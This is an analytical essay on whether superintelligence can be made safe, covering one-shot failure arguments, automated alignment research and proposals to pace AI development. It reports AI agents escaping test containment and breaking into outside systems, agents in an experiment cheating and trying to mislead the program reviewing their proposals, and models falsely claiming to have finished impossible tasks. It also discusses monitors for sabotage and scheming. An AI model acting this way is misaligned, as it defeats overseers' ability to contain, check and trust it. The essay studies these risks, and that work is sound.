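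Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem with space travel. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel had most likely leaked through valves during its 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics, had experience from earlier probes and had tested the equipment on Earth, but none of this reproduced those 11 months. With Viking 1, an earlier probe, engineers could correct mistakes by sending new software from Earth. In 1982 an update they sent accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, and they never regained contact.

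Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AI systems, but he thinks they won't learn enough. He also thinks gradual progress doesn't solve the problem, and gives the example of France in 1940. The German army crossed the border one battalion at a time, but the French still couldn't rebuild their defences in time.

These examples show that one-shot projects can fail despite great care, but Yudkowsky chose examples that failed. Germany also had only one attempt at its invasion, and it succeeded. Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), notes that people got the Moon landing right the first time by practising in situations that were similar enough and less dangerous. He adds that having only one attempt isn't a problem in itself. A person who drinks from a new bottle of water has no second chance if it is poisoned, but hardly anyone worries, because it almost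 certainly isn't. So Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that failure is likely.

### The reply that ability rises in steps

The main reply is that AI will gain responsibility gradually. One participant in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expects each generation of AI to get more responsibility than the last, like an official who runs a town, then a province, and only later a country. For people to get no warning, every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The participant thinks this is highly unlikely. Catastrophe is still possible, but it would come after people had seen several increasingly serious failures and not dealt with them properly.

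Others in the discussion were not convinced. Developers can improve their monitoring each time it catches a model scheming, but they will find out whether it catches all scheming only when a model has a real chance to take over. If a model briefly considers a takeover and drops the idea because it would fail, the monitoring may miss this, and the developers will wrongly think they have solved the problem.

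The reply also depends on how large the steps between generations are. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) points out that within about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. If general ability rose that fast, there might be only one or two generations between a system people could easily control and one they couldn't. The disagreement depends heavily on this timing. One commenter on *The Problem* guessed that three years with nearly human-level systems would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

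Carlsmith questions whether there has to be a single critical moment. He distinguishes three cases: one AI could take over by itself, several would have to cooperate, or many would have to seek power separately at around the same time. If no AI can take over alone, one bad system doesn't have to be fatal. He thinks people should aim to keep any AI from being able to do so, but he expects that stopping AI systems from cooperating will become harder as people rely on some of them to restrain others.

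In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, several participants concluded that both sides accept that a first critical attempt may come and that people can learn something beforehand, but disagree about how much of it will still apply. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, thinks that preparation with weaker systems can substantially reduce the risk, and that Yudkowsky has never properly explained why it can't. This seems right. Examples such as the Mars Observer show that lessons sometimes fail to transfer, but not how often that will happen with AI.

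### What the incidents of 2026 show

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. People who expect to learn from failures at each step of AI development can point out that they had predicted this kind of failure, which was serious enough to get attention but in which nobody permanently lost control. Both companies paused some of their work and strengthened their safeguards.

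Yudkowsky and Soares can point to the same incidents. The agents escaped environments meant to contain them, the companies found out only afterwards, and OpenAI had further incidents after tightening its controls. If developers can't reliably contain systems that people still partly understand, it is hard to be confident about containing much more capable ones.

Both sides expected failures like these, so the incidents do little to show which side is right. They are better evidence against the view that agents would never cause this kind of trouble. They also show little about what a system would do if it had a real chance of taking over, because these agents were trying to do well in a test.

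One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested comparing how fast a system goes wrong with how fast people can notice and correct it. Outsiders could make this comparison for future incidents if companies recorded when each failure began, when someone noticed it and when it stopped. The results would support Yudkowsky and Soares if detection times stayed the same while agents did more damage per hour, and the other side if companies caught failures earlier with each generation of agents.

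### Is the subject unfalsifiable, or political?

James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls claims about superintelligence "politics masked as predictions". He argues that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligent machines are building them. In his view, the warnings make them look like indispensable guardians who need huge investments and little regulation, while attention moves away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant algorithmic surveillance.

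O'Sullivan may be right about some executives' motives, but a claim can be convenient and still be true. His explanation also doesn't fit MIRI, which wants governments to stop the companies from building such machines. He notes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI placed its strongest duties on developers of the largest models, which is a strange result if talk of catastrophe is supposed to keep regulation away. His point about attention is stronger, because governments have limited staff and money, but it is about priorities and doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

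The charge of unfalsifiability is more serious for a would-be science. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers no "testable theory that can be falsified with data" (quoted in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*). They have an interest in the question too, since they wrote the essay for the website of their company, Mechanize, whose work their critics say will destroy the world. A commenter on the piece that quotes them replied that current models probably know they couldn't take over, and so may not try.

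This reply may be correct, but if bad behaviour shows that AI is dangerous and good behaviour shows only that it is waiting, no behaviour could count against the theory. That would violate probability theory, under which if bad behaviour would make someone more worried, good behaviour has to make them at least slightly less worried. In the example of the lenient test, 69% of methods pass and the estimate for them rises from 30% to 39%, while 31% fail and the estimate for them falls to about 10%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by how often each result happens, is the original 30%. Yudkowsky himself explained this rule in a 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

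Evidence could show parts of the theory to be wrong. The theory would be less plausible if AI stopped improving near human level, or if safety methods kept working on new generations of AI without changes. One participant in the discussion of the book said he would think better of current methods if models scored close to zero on tests of bad behaviour, or if researchers completely explained GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019. He added that neither result would probably change his overall view, which suggests that much of it rests on something harder to test.

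Narayanan and Kapoor object on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call a risk "speculative" if people don't know whether it is above zero, and they put catastrophes caused by misaligned AI in this category. They don't think governments should base drastic policies on such risks, and they prefer measures that would make society more resilient whichever view is right. Their category includes risks that future research could clarify, so it doesn't put the subject beyond science. Their own theory is also hard to test soon, because it predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades. Until then, Narayanan and Kapoor can accept rapid progress in the laboratory without giving up their theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares can do the same with slow adoption by businesses.

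*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Some experts expect the first country or company with superintelligence to dominate all the others, some expect people to lose control and probably die out, and some expect AI to replace a great deal of human work without overturning the existing order. The first two groups mostly agree about how fast AI will improve but disagree about whether its owners can control it. Benchmark results can therefore count against the third group's view, but only evidence about safety methods can settle the argument about control.

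### The calculation about the atmosphere

Scientists have had to reason about an unrepeatable catastrophe before. In 1942, while American physicists were planning the atomic bomb, Edward Teller wondered whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air and ignite the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in 1946, set out the argument in detail. Five atomic bombs had exploded by then, but the physicists were considering much larger ones.

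The calculation compares the energy that fusion would add to the air with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction can't sustain itself. Nobody had good measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so the physicists made a deliberately pessimistic assumption, and the losses were still larger. The report nevertheless ended by recommending further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

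The physicists had several advantages that AI researchers lack. Nitrogen is the same in a laboratory as in the sky, and it behaves no differently when someone is studying it. Experiments had repeatedly confirmed the laws that govern energy and radiation. The physicists also only had to determine whether one number was larger than another, so they could assume the worst about what they didn't know and still get an answer. Nobody has found a comparable pair of numbers for superintelligence, or knows what a pessimistic but realistic assumption about its abilities would be.

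Predictions based on good physics can still be wrong. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll and expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It was 15 million, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists at Los Alamos had been confident in this prediction, as they had been in their correct prediction that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

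### What a testable prediction would look like

The claims "superintelligence will be uncontrollable" and "we will learn as we go" are both too vague to test. A testable prediction would specify the systems, the measurement, the conditions and the result that would count against it, and researchers would publish it before running the test.

Suppose a laboratory has a program that watches AI agents for sabotage. It could publish the following prediction, whose numbers are again only illustrative:

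> This monitor, without changes, will catch at least 90% of planted sabotage by models that score 15 points higher than today's best on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while flagging no more than 1% of honest work.

If progress continues at its recent rate, the answer would be available in about a year. An independent team would choose the acts of sabotage and train agents to evade the monitor, since the Go experiments showed how misleading a test without a determined attacker can be. The team would also hide the tests among real tasks and measure whether the agents could tell them apart, because the result would be weaker evidence if they could.

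The laboratory should repeat the test on each generation, because the pattern matters more than any single score. If the monitor caught 97%, then 94%, then 90%, people would have time to see the decline and respond. If it caught 97%, then 96%, then 40%, the argument that each step provides a warning would be much weaker. Neither pattern would show what a system would do once it could win, but a sudden drop while failures were still survivable would be a good reason not to build a system that could win.

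Both sides should also state in advance how likely they think success is. If one says 80% and the other says 30%, a success should shift the odds towards the first side by a factor of about 2.7, and a failure should shift them towards the second by a factor of 3.5. If both say 80%, the test may still be useful to the laboratory, but it can't show which side understands superintelligence better.

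## Could the science be ready in time, and who would do it?

Safety research has so far moved much more slowly than the systems it studies. Irving and colleagues proposed debate between AI systems in 2018. Eight years later, the best evidence that debate works in training was a single experiment on mathematics problems. METR estimates that the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, it grows about 4,000-fold in seven years.

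### People, money and time

Few people do this research. Longterm Wiki's *Field Building and Community* cites an estimate by Stephen McAleese that the equivalent of 1,100 full-time people worked on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research, and the rest did other work such as policy.

The number of technical safety researchers has been growing by about 21% a year. Research that makes AI more capable seems to be growing faster, perhaps by 30% to 40% a year, though nobody has a proper count. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. If both trends continue until 2030, with capability research growing by 35% a year, the 600 technical safety researchers would become about 1,560, but the number of capability researchers per safety researcher would rise by more than 70%.

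Estimates of funding are rougher still. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources*, whose summary a language model wrote, puts safety funding at $150 million to $400 million a year and capability funding at 10,000 times as much. That would be $1.5 trillion to $4 trillion a year, far more than the industry could plausibly spend on research. The true ratio is probably much smaller but still very large. Britain's Alignment Project could fund only about one in thirteen applications, which suggests the field is short of money as well as people.

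How much this matters depends on when superintelligence arrives, and forecasts range from about a year to several decades. Even one group's forecasts can change a lot. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI systems programming autonomously in 2027. The group later moved its date for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing. If 2030 is about right, the field can't train enough people in time, which is the main reason AI companies want AI systems to do most of the work.

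### Automated researchers with a score to improve

OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher but never finished one. Anthropic has since tried the idea on a small scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure with public benchmarks.

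| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that it represents as false |
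| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained a small language model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents could build on each other's results.

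The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model scored 0.6 before training and 0.8 afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 1. To combine results from several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, which multiplies n fractions and takes the nth root. The ordinary average of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 is about 0.33, but their geometric mean is 0, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on some benchmarks and ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

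The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, their top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour.

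Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could test and revise their methods while the researchers had to submit an idea without trying it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical measurement error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high by chance. The strongest researchers at AI companies might also have had better ideas, with more time and better incentives.

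In another experiment, some agents started from one of the human ideas and others chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so the agents didn't seem to need a person to point them to the right part of the human research. Human ideas may still have helped, since all the agents had read that research first.

The experiment most relevant to superintelligence had a weaker model align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

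Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a lucky score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result. The agents weren't trying especially hard to avoid detection, so the same monitoring might miss more cheating by agents that were.

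### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional computing power to answer each question. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would any conference submission.

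The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as important findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They also had AI reviewers check their drafts. The reviewers found many of the problems the authors later found, but the agents usually added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

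Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also took part, had already argued that AI will change society slowly. But Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and released what they could of the agents' work so others could check their judgement. They also repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents, and saw nearly all the same problems.

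Opus 4.8 therefore succeeded in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where a score showed the agents after each attempt whether they had made progress. It failed in Kirgis and colleagues' work, where the agents had to judge for themselves what would count as a good answer and when to start again. Later models may be better at making these judgments. But many of the questions that matter most for superintelligence have no score, such as whether a monitor that works today would still work on a system that could deceive it.

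### Research that nobody can fully check

If people can't tell whether a superhuman system is safe, they may also be unable to tell whether an AI's research on that system is correct. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that handing the research over to AI could fail even if none of the AIs were trying to sabotage it.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, imagine a series of AI systems, each of which helps people estimate how likely the next is to pursue a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, developers use the next system, including to help assess its successor. One overconfident assessment could then put a misaligned system in charge of checking the systems that follow.

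Some of the work is easy to check, such as whether a program runs. But somebody also has to judge what an experiment on a weaker model implies about a stronger one, and experts can be confidently wrong about such questions. In the 19th century most physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until new experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. Science usually recovers from such mistakes because wrong theories eventually fail in practice. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this, because the failure might be a catastrophe.

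Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AIs that do research to be especially hard to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the others. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test of scheming. Today's models already misreport difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29% of the time to have finished an impossible programming task.

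A large amount of evidence may also be weaker than it looks. Suppose five studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of missing a serious problem. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. But if all five rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that error would make them all miss the problem, the chance is at least 5%. Copies of the same model are likely to share assumptions like this because they were trained on the same data.

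Human research has these weaknesses too, and if superintelligence is only a few years away, the alternative to automated research may be very little research. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. This keeps the AI's work on questions with a measurable answer. Developers could also plant known mistakes in automated research and count how many the reviewers catch, although this would test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that people had thought of.

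### Research by people and AI together

Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that AI companies should stop trying to build systems that improve themselves without human help. Companies would instead train AI to be a good research partner, with benchmarks for skills such as choosing problems, designing experiments and working out why experiments fail. People and AI would do this work together, and both would become more capable.

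Weston and Foerster claim that people and AI working together would do the research faster, because they are good at different things, and more safely, because people could steer it at each step. They don't test either claim. Kirgis and colleagues' results give some support to the claim about speed, since their agents lacked the judgement that an experienced colleague could have supplied. Chen and colleagues' results count against it for problems with a clear score, where human guidance made no measurable difference.

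If people became the slowest part of the research process, companies would have a strong incentive to leave them out. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outperform people in more and more areas, and they expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Approval from a person who no longer understands the research would not be much of a safeguard. Co-improvement may therefore be most valuable in the years when people can still learn enough from working with AI to supervise somewhat stronger systems.

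### Making the machines wait for the science

If the research can't go much faster, developers could build more slowly. The strictest proposal with wide support is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Zvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of people agreed in the organisers' own poll and 5% supported the status quo.

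The statement doesn't specify whose agreement would count as a consensus, or what evidence should persuade them. A few determined sceptics could keep the ban in place if nearly all experts had to agree, and a consensus might mean very little if companies could choose the experts.

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Several companies in several countries would keep building more capable systems, but slowly and openly. Axios' *First look* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that companies should publish "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. The evidence would therefore come from solving alignment step by step over about a decade, while rivals and independent researchers watched. The year 2040 is a date in a scenario, and reaching it wouldn't show that anyone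 had solved alignment.

Employees of the AI companies have made a more modest request. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune (2026) quoted them, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Zvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They therefore didn't need to say what evidence would allow companies to speed up again.

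In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further that September and called for slower progress now. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and confirm that it had taken enough time to make its models safe. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and limits, and governments would try to reach a global agreement.

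Safety cases are a more exact way to decide when a company has done enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where accidents can kill people have long used them. A developer might claim, for example, that a model can't escape from its test environment, and support this with the results of attempts to break out and an estimate of how much better the next model will be. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training, so a regulator could demand a safety case before a training run starts. Under OpenAI's November proposal, laboratories would likewise have to demonstrate their safeguards before passing each limit on capability.

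A safety case for a future training run is much harder to make than one for a finished model, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer would have to predict the new model's abilities from smaller models and commit to stopping if the predictions were wrong. A regulator could also receive the kind of convincing but mistaken assessment that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

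### What companies and governments did next

Amodei's rivals strongly supported his essay. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the idea but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would limit misuse by outsiders but wouldn't prevent an accident inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still undergoing tests.

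In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models;
- they would have to test the models and submit to audits;
- outside evaluators would work inside the companies;
- speed limits would prevent AI from taking over the whole process of improving itself;
- the law would also pace progress at the frontier more generally.

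He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports the principles but doubts that they would have enough force, because a company could meet the legal requirements with a risk report that revealed very little. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law and another that it uses itself. He also thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He found no explanation in Amodei's essay of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or how Amodei would find out if he was wrong.

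### The costs of waiting

People could die because of a delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AI would otherwise prevent a million deaths a year, two million more people would die during a two-year delay. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save the same number on average if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 4,000. It will seem clearly worthwhile to people who put the risk of extinction at several per cent and a terrible waste to those who put it near zero. Nobody can measure how much two years of research would reduce the risk, so the calculation mostly shows where the two sides disagree.

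Supporters of delay also point out that progress would continue during a slowdown. In *AI 2040* the economy roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work. This may be far too optimistic about what AI can do, but a world changing that fast would still have plenty of new technology.

Rivalry is a more practical objection. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the leaders of American AI companies increasingly think they may have to slow down, but any company that did so alone would risk losing ground to its rivals. Countries face the same problem. President Trump rejected Amodei's call, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance, as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the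 Hardest Test*. Amodei also supported tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which made that reading easier.

An agreement would need inspections so that each side could check whether the other was cheating. Imperfect inspections could be enough. If they reliably uncovered a secret project within three months, a country would gain only about three months by cheating, which might not be worth ending the agreement. A slowdown may also withstand cheating better than a complete halt. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little on rivals that were still making progress with many more chips, but it could gain a great deal on countries that had dismantled theirs. Supporters of an international halt concede that inspections could leak secrets, that the United States would give up its lead, and that some governments might misuse the powers needed for enforcement.

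Some evidence suggests that governments can at least delay the release of a model. In 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and American officials' concerns led OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune. The United States and China have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. None of this shows that governments could enforce limits on training, since a company or country can train models in secret.

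In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry decide. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Limiting the pace of development can protect whichever company is ahead. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and his November principles are intended for legislation. But lawmakers who depend on the companies for information about their models may write rules that suit the companies.

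### Does safety research speed up the race?

Work on safety can also make AI more useful, and so bring superintelligence closer. Training on human feedback started as alignment research, and companies used it to turn language models into products people wanted to pay for. Better alignment would make AI systems more useful for automated research. Chen and colleagues' apparatus could probably improve a model's programming ability if someone gave its agents programming benchmarks instead of safety benchmarks.

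Safety-minded companies may have a similar effect. Amodei wants Anthropic to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safer practices to attract staff and customers. He thinks this works best if Anthropic is the leading company, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi replies that this also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what is needed.

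Amodei answers that other companies would build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have a careful one among the leaders. This is plausible, but every company in the race could use the same argument. Researchers can reduce the problem by concentrating on work that makes systems easier to check without making them much more capable, such as tests for hidden sabotage. The objection would also be much weaker if the law made companies wait for evidence of safety. Good safety research would still let them go ahead sooner, but only because they had met the law's conditions.

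### If control turns out to be impossible

Roman Yampolskiy doubts that more time would help, because he thinks people will never be able to control a superintelligence. The proof that no program can recognise every harmful program doesn't show that he is right, since it rules out only a perfect checker. But nobody has shown that control is possible either, and a delay would give researchers time to investigate.

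If Yampolskiy were right, the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence would stay in place, because scientists would never agree that building such a system was safe. The AI Futures Project thinks people can delay superintelligence but not forever, so its plan would eventually run into the problem he describes. Anthropic's promise to stop depends on the company recognising that it has failed, and it has strong commercial reasons not to. Repeated failure over ten well-funded years would be evidence for Yampolskiy's view, but people who wanted to continue could still ask for another ten years. A promise to stop would be more credible if it included a specific result that would trigger it, such as monitors missing more sabotage with each new generation of models.
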